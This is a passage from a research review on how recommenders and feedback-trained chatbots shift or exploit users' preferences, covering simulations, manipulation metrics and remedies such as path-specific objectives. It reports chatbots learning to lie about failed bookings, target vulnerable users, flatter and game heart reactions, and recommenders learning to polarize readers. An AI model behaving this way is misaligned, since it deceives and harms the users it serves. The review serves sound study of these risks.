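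**Hedonic adaptation** is the tendency for pleasure or disappointment to fade, leaving people about as happy as before. The user drifts back to a fixed baseline, b, whatever the recommender shows:

new p = p + a(b − p)

The evidence behind these rules varies. For mere exposure, Curmei and colleagues cite an analysis of about 200 studies. For hedonic adaptation, they rely on short experiments like those with songs and paintings. They consider operant conditioning the hardest to apply because most of the research used animals and concerns behaviour, so concluding that preferences also change requires a further assumption.

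### The same articles, opposite shifts

The choice of rule can reverse the effect of a recommendation. Suppose political views lie on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and every article is at one end or the other. A reader whose view and baseline are both −0.4 rates left-wing articles at 0.4 and right-wing ones at −0.4. This reader has long seen only left-wing articles and has come to expect a rating of 0.4.

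When a is 0.1 and there is no noise, seven more articles have these effects. For operant conditioning, each past rating counts 90 percent as much as the one after it.

| Rule | Position after seven right-wing articles | Position after seven left-wing articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.33 | −0.71 |
| Operant conditioning | −0.61 | −0.40 |
| Hedonic adaptation | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The right-wing articles turn the reader into a moderate conservative under mere exposure, but push the reader further left under operant conditioning, because each article disappoints the reader, who then moves away from it. This backlash is much the same as under the rule in the political news simulation, where articles from the reader's own side also change nothing.

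A recommender's incentive to influence this reader differs under each rule. With operant conditioning, it could get a rating of 0.61 instead of 0.4 for a left-wing article after seven poor ratings. With mere exposure, it could get 0.71 by showing the reader what they already like. This makes the reader more extreme, but it doesn't require lower ratings first, so a myopic recommender would do the same. With hedonic adaptation, influencing the reader would not improve the ratings.

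Whether a recommender sacrifices early clicks to change its users' preferences therefore depends partly on how those preferences change. That sacrifice made manipulation easy to recognize in the political news study. If people change mainly through mere exposure, it might never appear, even on a platform that shifts its users' views a great deal.

### How the three kinds of user behave over time

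Curmei's group simulated each rule with several recommenders. One showed items at random, one always showed the same item, and one always showed the item with the highest predicted rating. The others used softmax to favour items with higher predicted ratings. The recommenders estimated preferences from ratings, but the patterns were similar when the researchers gave them the true preferences.

With mere exposure, random recommendations left users with weak preferences that fluctuated around zero. Preferences converged on one item when the recommender showed that item repeatedly or always showed the predicted favourite. With softmax, preferences kept shifting across the range of items, and ratings stayed fairly steady even as the content changed.

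Operant conditioning produced cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. A user who liked an item more than expected grew fonder of it. The recommender that always picked the favourite kept showing it, and the user's expectations rose to match. Eventually a small disappointment reduced the user's interest, which lowered their ratings. Expectations fell more slowly than ratings, so the user became more disappointed. The user ended up with almost no preferences until another item exceeded their lowered expectations.

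Hedonic adaptation on its own brought users back to their baseline under every recommender. When combined with either of the other effects, it limited how far users' preferences moved but did not stop the wandering or the cycles.

These patterns differ enough to test. Steady ratings despite changing content would suggest mere exposure, and regular cycles would suggest operant conditioning. Curmei and colleagues knew of no evidence in psychology for such cycles and say this may be a weakness of their formula. They did not compare any of the three rules with platform data.

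The researchers did show that a recommender can get better results by influencing users who respond to mere exposure. They designed a recommender "with momentum" that shows only items in the direction the user's estimated preferences have just moved. It does worse than ordinary softmax for users whose tastes never change. For users who respond to mere exposure, it achieved both higher ratings and more varied consumption, because it kept pushing them to new tastes. A company that judged its recommender by engagement and diversity would count this as an improvement. But the researchers wrote the strategy themselves, so the result doesn't show that a learning algorithm would find it.

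### What Curmei's group object to in other models

The paper also criticizes several recent models of changing preferences, including the 2021 version of Carroll's, which used the same theory of chosen preferences. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both studies.

The objection is that Carroll's group never discuss whether the theory, or the effect it describes, is relevant to recommender systems. If they had named a psychological effect, they could have looked for settings where their users behave as it predicts. For example, they could have tried an even mix of content. With that mix, mere exposure weakens all preferences towards zero, while Carroll's users keep equally strong preferences and drift to 80°.

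Curmei's group make a milder complaint about a model of music listeners by Sanna Passino and colleagues. The model uses the same formula as the one for mere exposure, but its designers present it as pure mathematics. If they had drawn on the psychology, they might have let preferences change at a different speed when music is only playing in the background.

Two other models lead to extreme preferences. In Jiang and colleagues' model, repeated recommendations make a user's interest grow without limit, which Curmei's group consider implausible. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, the recommender's estimate of a user's preferences directly changes the true preferences. In reality, an estimate can affect people only through what the recommender shows them.

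By the same standards, the other two safety studies are mixed. Krueger's group name a psychological effect that doesn't match the rule they wrote, and their readership usually ends up with only one type of reader. Kasirzadeh and Evans name a relevant effect and cite an experiment on it. They also capped clicks to keep their readers plausible, because their rule would otherwise raise the chance of a click above 100 percent.

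Carroll's group could reply that to test whether their method recovers preferences, they needed simulated users whose preferences change by a known rule, even if real people's preferences change differently. This is a fair defense of the estimation experiments, but a weaker defense of the claim that penalties would protect people. A penalty that works for users who choose their tastes might fail for users who merely get used to things.

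### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments that change real people's feeds avoid the need to choose a rule for how preferences change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports one of the largest, conducted with 23,377 users during the 2020 US presidential election. Researchers cut the amount of content these users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users then saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had specified in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, views of the candidates and belief in false claims.

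This is evidence against a strong, general backlash. If people reacted to opposing content as quickly as the simulated readers do, and their attitudes moved with their clicks, ideological extremity should have risen. The result also counts against a strong mere-exposure effect, under which seeing less like-minded content should have made people more moderate. Both effects could have occurred and cancelled out, but only if they were about equal in size.

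The effect may have been small partly because removing a third of the posts from like-minded friends would mostly remove posts that weren't about politics. Most of what Facebook users saw in 2020 came from like-minded sources, but only a small fraction of what they saw was political information or news.

Broader changes, such as using social media less or not at all, can have larger effects. According to the 2022 systematic review, causal studies in established democracies found that social media use and internet use both increased political polarization. Such studies compare use with less use or none, so they can't separate the recommender's influence from that of friends, advertisers and the news.

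### What a null result leaves open

In the Facebook experiment, researchers chose one way to change feeds. A recommender trained to exploit its influence would look for whatever works on each person, as the one in the political news simulation did. An experiment that treats everyone alike can miss opportunities that such a recommender would use.

Suppose a certain kind of post moves 4 percent of people by half a standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average shift is 0.02 standard deviations. In an experiment with 23,377 people in two equal groups, a difference would need to be about 0.026 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, unless the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers, so they would probably report no effect. A recommender that could identify the susceptible 4 percent from their clicks would shift each of them by the full half a standard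 deviation.

Everyone in the experiment already used Facebook, and both groups kept using it, so the experiment shows what happens when a platform adjusts its feed but not what people would be like if they had never had one. If years of recommendations had already changed people's tastes, a partial change to their feeds over one election might not undo that, and the two groups would still look alike.

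Another limitation is that the eight measures track attitudes, while a recommender gains from clicks. If Dana's app shifted her interest from gardening to politics, it would get more clicks. But her opinions of the candidates and of the other party might stay the same, and all eight measures would then miss the change.

Null results make some kinds of manipulation less likely. A recommender gains little by giving up clicks to polarize people if the effect is tiny or soon fades, and precise experiments put an upper limit on the effect of a given change in the feed. Null results count most against the idea that any feed with more of one side's content quickly changes everyone's views.

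In 2022, Carroll's group wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders influence preferences in undesirable or manipulative ways in practice. A more direct test would randomly assign people to a myopic recommender or to one trained for long-term engagement, then show both groups the same varied set of items, so that any difference in their choices could not come from what was available. Repeating the comparison some weeks after both groups had returned to the same feed would show whether the change lasts.

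## Do the findings survive in other simulated environments?

Researchers can also test a result by checking whether it holds for simulated users who follow different rules. One later group reused the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues. Others created new simulated users, and since 2024 some of these have been language models that rate a chatbot's replies.

### Taking away the credit for changing readers

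In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of a system's environment *delicate* if designers would find it hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A reader's political interests would qualify, because nobody can write down which interests people ought to have, and a recommender could do harm by trying to change them.

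In ordinary training, a system gets credit for everything its actions do to its reward. With a *path-specific objective*, it gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Let zₐ be the course a reader's interests would take after an action a, and z₀ the course they would take after some default action. If U(a, z) is the total reward from taking action a while interests follow course z, then

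ordinary training maximizes E[U(a, zₐ)]

path-specific training maximizes E[U(a, z₀)]

Suppose the default is that Dana's tastes stay as they were at the start. After ten political articles, she would click on 80 percent of political ones, but the app would still get credit for only 0.3 clicks each time it showed one. It would get 0.5 for each gardening article, so it would gain nothing by turning her towards politics.

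Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. Designers can hold people's interests fixed, predict how they would develop under a recommender the designers trust, or assume a simple rule for how they normally develop. These defaults resemble the safe shifts in the Carroll study, but a path-specific objective only withholds credit and adds no penalty.

In a small example, a program is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. A program with a path-specific objective takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, though, it takes the short path, because it has no goal of keeping the person where they were.

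### Running the news service again

For the news service, Farquhar's group treated readers' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because they saw nothing wrong with a service earning loyalty by being good. They kept the 20 recommenders and the population-based training (PBT), and ran each condition 100 times for 2,000 steps. In the path-specific versions, PBT instead ranked the recommenders by how well each would have done if it had not affected its readers' interests.

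Under all three defaults, interests drifted less than with ordinary PBT, and slightly less again when the default was a random recommender. The group plotted this reduction but did not quantify it. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

PBT ran in both conditions here, so this experiment gives better evidence than the original comparison that PBT favours recommenders partly because they have changed their readers' interests. It also shows that interests matter separately from loyalty, which the new scoring did not change. But the readers in this version click by a different rule, so the experiment cannot show what caused the shift in the original one.

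Context swapping, the remedy that had failed in the original news service, did worse here. It slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift in users' interests, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and the interests drifted further.

Path-specific scoring did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some, because these readers grow fonder of whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, that is, if unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

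They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalizing. A recommender would radicalize this user even if it had no incentive to change them. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

The method also needs a good model of the user. Beyond a single step, experiments on people can't identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because nobody can observe what a reader would have clicked on if they had developed different interests. A simulation can calculate those clicks, but a company would have to trust its simulated users, as it would with Carroll's forecasts.

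### Better understanding or more manipulation?

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) examines ordinary recommendation algorithms. One algorithm may get more clicks than another because it identifies what users like more accurately, or because it exploits weaknesses in how they choose. To distinguish these causes, the researchers first show each simulated user every item on its own and record the chance of a click. They count the items with the highest chances as the user's favourites.

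They then compare each list with an *unbiased ranking*, which orders the same items by how likely the user initially was to click on them. If C is the share of items the user clicks and F is the share of those clicks that go to favourites, the list's *Manipulation Score* is

exp( max{(F_U − F)/(F_U + F), 0} + max{(C − C_U)/(C_U + C), 0} )

where U marks the values for the unbiased ranking. The score is 1 for a list with no more clicks and no smaller a share on favourites, and can't exceed e², or about 7.4. If an unbiased ranking gets clicks on 20 percent of items, with 80 percent of them on favourites, and another list gets 22 percent and 60 percent, that list scores 1.21.

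Zhu's group wanted to measure manipulation that gains clicks, but the formula adds the two parts separately. A recommender that shows people the wrong things can score high without gaining any clicks. One that gains clicks without drawing any away from people's favourites also scores above 1.

The simplest experiment uses a decoy. Users choose between a fast, expensive way to travel, a slow, cheap one, and a decoy that is slower than the cheap option and costs twice as much. They try to avoid regret, which is the total amount by which an option is worse than each alternative on time and price. The decoy costs less than the fast option, so it adds 0.4 to the fast option's regret. It adds nothing to the cheap option's regret because it is both slower and more expensive than that option.

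Users favour the fast option when they see each option alone. Listing the cheap option and its decoy first raises the click rate only from 25.6 to 26.4 percent, but the fast option's share of the clicks falls from 50 to 24 percent. Part of this fall comes from moving the fast option to third place, where users look only 60 percent of the time. The extra clicks come from how people compare options and not from any change in their preferences, so this is not user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it.

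### Which algorithms and data scored worst?

For a more realistic test, the researchers used a model of user clicks learned from web search logs, with 35,000 queries. They trained three standard algorithms on equal numbers of unbiased and *greedy* lists. A greedy list uses the order with the most expected clicks out of all possible orders.

| Ranking | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Manipulation Score |
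|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| Greedy | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

Zhu and colleagues single out SetRank, which processes the whole list at once and so can learn how items affect each other. But LambdaFM, which scores items one at a time, has the worst score of the three trained algorithms, though it gets barely more clicks than DeepFM.

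The training data made a larger difference. As the share of greedy lists in it rose, all three algorithms got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. None of the three plans ahead; they learned from the results of a manipulative ranking. Companies often train a new recommender on logs from the previous one, so an algorithm could learn manipulative behaviour this way even if its own training gave it no incentive to manipulate.

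For longer interactions, the researchers defined *Preference Shift*, which compares a user's ranking of items before and after. If nₖ is the number of items that appear in the top k both times, then

Preference Shift = 1 − (1 − p) · Σ pᵏ⁻¹ · nₖ/k

where the sum runs over every depth k, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The result is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with nothing in common. Swapping only the first two items gives 1 − p. Because the measure considers only order, it would give 0 for the strong-left reader of political news, who always liked left-wing articles best, however polarized that reader became.

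One experiment used simulated users like those in RecSim, whose interests move towards topics with better content. A hand-written planner got fewer clicks than an unbiased recommender in the first nine of 20 rounds and more from the tenth round on. Its Preference Shift was 0.020, compared with 0.002 for the unbiased recommender. The researchers then trained two click predictors on data from both recommenders. The predictor that took recent clicks into account caused a shift of 0.014, and the one that ignored them caused a shift of 0.007. RecSim's developers had presented a similar movement towards better topics as a success, whereas Zhu's group count it as manipulation.

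The last experiment used simulated players learned from a games company's logs. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to get clicks caused a Preference Shift of 0.77. One that always followed users' initial preferences still caused 0.65, so most of the shift happened without any attempt to raise clicks. When the training data came entirely from the click-maximizing recommender, algorithms that tracked recent clicks caused slightly more shift than versions that did not, but they caused less when the data was mostly unbiased.

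Zhu and colleagues conclude that "real users" can be manipulated, but these tests involved only models learned from real people's logs.

### Users who form habits

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who learn as well. Each user has a habit system, which values actions by the rewards they have brought before, and a planning system, which works out their likely consequences. The value of an action is

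Q = β·Q_planning + (1 − β)·Q_habit

Suppose scrolling is worth 5 by habit and −2 when consequences are taken into account, while a walk is worth 1 to both systems. A user with β = 0.2 values scrolling at 3.6 and keeps scrolling, while a user with β = 0.8 values it at −0.6 and goes for the walk.

These users move between healthy states, short and prolonged sessions on social media, and the aftereffects of overuse. A short session may have, for example, a 50 percent chance of becoming a prolonged one. The recommender has two modules. *PutIn* gets a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. *PutOut* gets a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. In the paired version, every interaction updates both modules.

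The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. They compared the design with a recommender made of two PutIn modules. There, users for whom most content was addictive mostly became addicted, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left. Adding PutOut, which earns points when people stay away, reduced addiction, but many users eventually stopped using the platform. Making PutIn learn more slowly helped. Paired training did best, with less addiction in every population and more users who alternated between social media and healthy activities. The result held when the recommender had 16 kinds of content to choose from instead of four.

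Livella's group describe these outcomes in words, without rates, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was or to check their statement that it did not reduce engagement. They acknowledge that addiction persisted in difficult conditions. PutOut has a practical advantage over Carroll's penalty, which depends on estimates of people's preferences. PutOut responds to long sessions, which a platform can measure, although someone has to decide when a session is too long.

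Both modules are simple trial-and-error learners that track which recommendations work, and neither plans how to change the user. The addiction develops because the user's habit system learns from the rewards, whereas the harm in the political news study came from what the recommender learned.

### From recommenders to chatbots

Companies can also train chatbots on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their chatbot, a small language model with ordinary safety training, talked to users played by other language models. Each round of training made replies like the highest-rated ones more likely and replies like the lowest-rated ones less likely.

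The users came from four kinds of situation:

- In **therapy-talk**, a user wants support for a harmful habit.
- In **booking-assistance**, a booking fails, but the user can't see the error.
- In **action-advice**, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In **political-questions**, a user asks about a topic on which they hold strong views.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits, lie about failed bookings, push users towards harmful choices and agree with extreme opinions.

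In therapy-talk, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users *gameable*, or willing to reward harmful replies. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others appropriate advice. The training method helps explain how so few users could have this effect. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that the method drew 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst. At 2 percent, about three of the 160 would involve a gameable user, and a single harmful reply with an unusually high rating could reach the top ten.

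The chatbot treated users differently according to who they were, like the recommender that worked out its readers' politics before polarizing them, but it did not have to change anyone first. Therapy-talk and political-questions end after one reply, so there the chatbot could only exploit what users already wanted. Action-advice comes closer to user tampering, because a user who takes the harmful action may enjoy it and rate later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up is unrealistic.

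The recommender studies also suggest that manipulation should increase when later rewards count for more. In exploratory tests with conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and the chatbot did not behave significantly worse than it did in conversations of one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to their training method, but the experiment does not show that a longer horizon makes chatbots more manipulative.

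Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes changed its form. When a second language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behaviour in therapy-talk, even when they made up 75 percent of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.

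### How much does the design of the users matter?

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 language models of different sizes in modified versions of three of these environments. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users. This gap shrank with model size in therapy-talk (rank correlation of −0.84) but grew in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72).

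The researchers traced the reversal to details of the set-up. Therapy-talk casts the chatbot as a therapist and tells it which users are vulnerable. In action-advice, it is a general assistant that has to infer this from how users write. Recasting the assistant as a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The results came close to those in therapy-talk only after the researchers also stated who was vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style. Harmful behaviour appeared in every environment, but testing only one would have misled someone about which models were riskier in the others. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for today's leading models.

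Training on the choices of other simulated audiences has produced similar harm. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had 20 simulated people choose between two sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, and trained language models on the winners. They tested two models for five kinds of harmful content, which became more common after training in nine of the ten cases. Disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of one model's social media posts. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8 to as low as 5.5 percent, even though the posts had become more popular.

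### Evidence from people who use chatbots

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions by one of their models, one written before training and one after. People chose the one written after training in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). So training on a simulated audience made the model more persuasive to humans, at least in sales. The test did not measure whether the false claims misled anyone.

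*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 530 people with simulated counterparts. The participants talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, and GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the chatbots correctly overall, but their predictions of an individual's judgements fell far short of the limit set by that person's own consistency. They also varied less than real people. This is a problem for studies of targeting, which depend on how particular people react.

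Training on people's preferences made the chatbots more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Both tendencies worry safety researchers, but the real participants preferred these chatbots in short conversations.

A live product can have the same problem. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. Hearts rose by 28 percent in a live test, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers trained too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to earn one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar bias in thumbs-up data, which led its developers to stop using such signals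 as a direct training reward. These cases show that systems learn to exploit feedback from real users, but they don't show that the systems changed what those users wanted.

### Which findings recur?

| Finding | Simulated users with whom it appeared |
|---|---|
| A recommender that plans ahead learns to change its users | Political news readers, users on the circle of tastes, RecSim users |
| Users change even if the recommender doesn't plan ahead | News service readers, users on the circle, users with habits |
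| A system singles out users it can exploit | Political news readers, chatbot users |
| PBT favours recommenders that change their readers | News service readers only, in two versions |
| Path-specific scoring reduces drift in interests | Readers in the second version of the news service only |
| A network estimates hidden preferences, and a penalty keeps them near a safe course | Users on the circle only |
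| A second module reduces overuse | Users with habits only |

The first three findings hold for simulated users that follow quite different rules, although in each case the designers built users that could be changed or exploited. The evidence for the remedies is much narrower because each group tested its own remedy on its own simulated users.

Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. Path-specific scoring would credit the recommender with 0.4 clicks for showing the strong-left reader of political news a left-wing article and 0.1 for a right-wing one, however polarized the reader had become. The recommender would then have no incentive to polarize that reader. On the circle of tastes, the same scoring should remove the incentive to move users to 270°, but it might not stop the smaller shift that the myopic recommender caused without that incentive.
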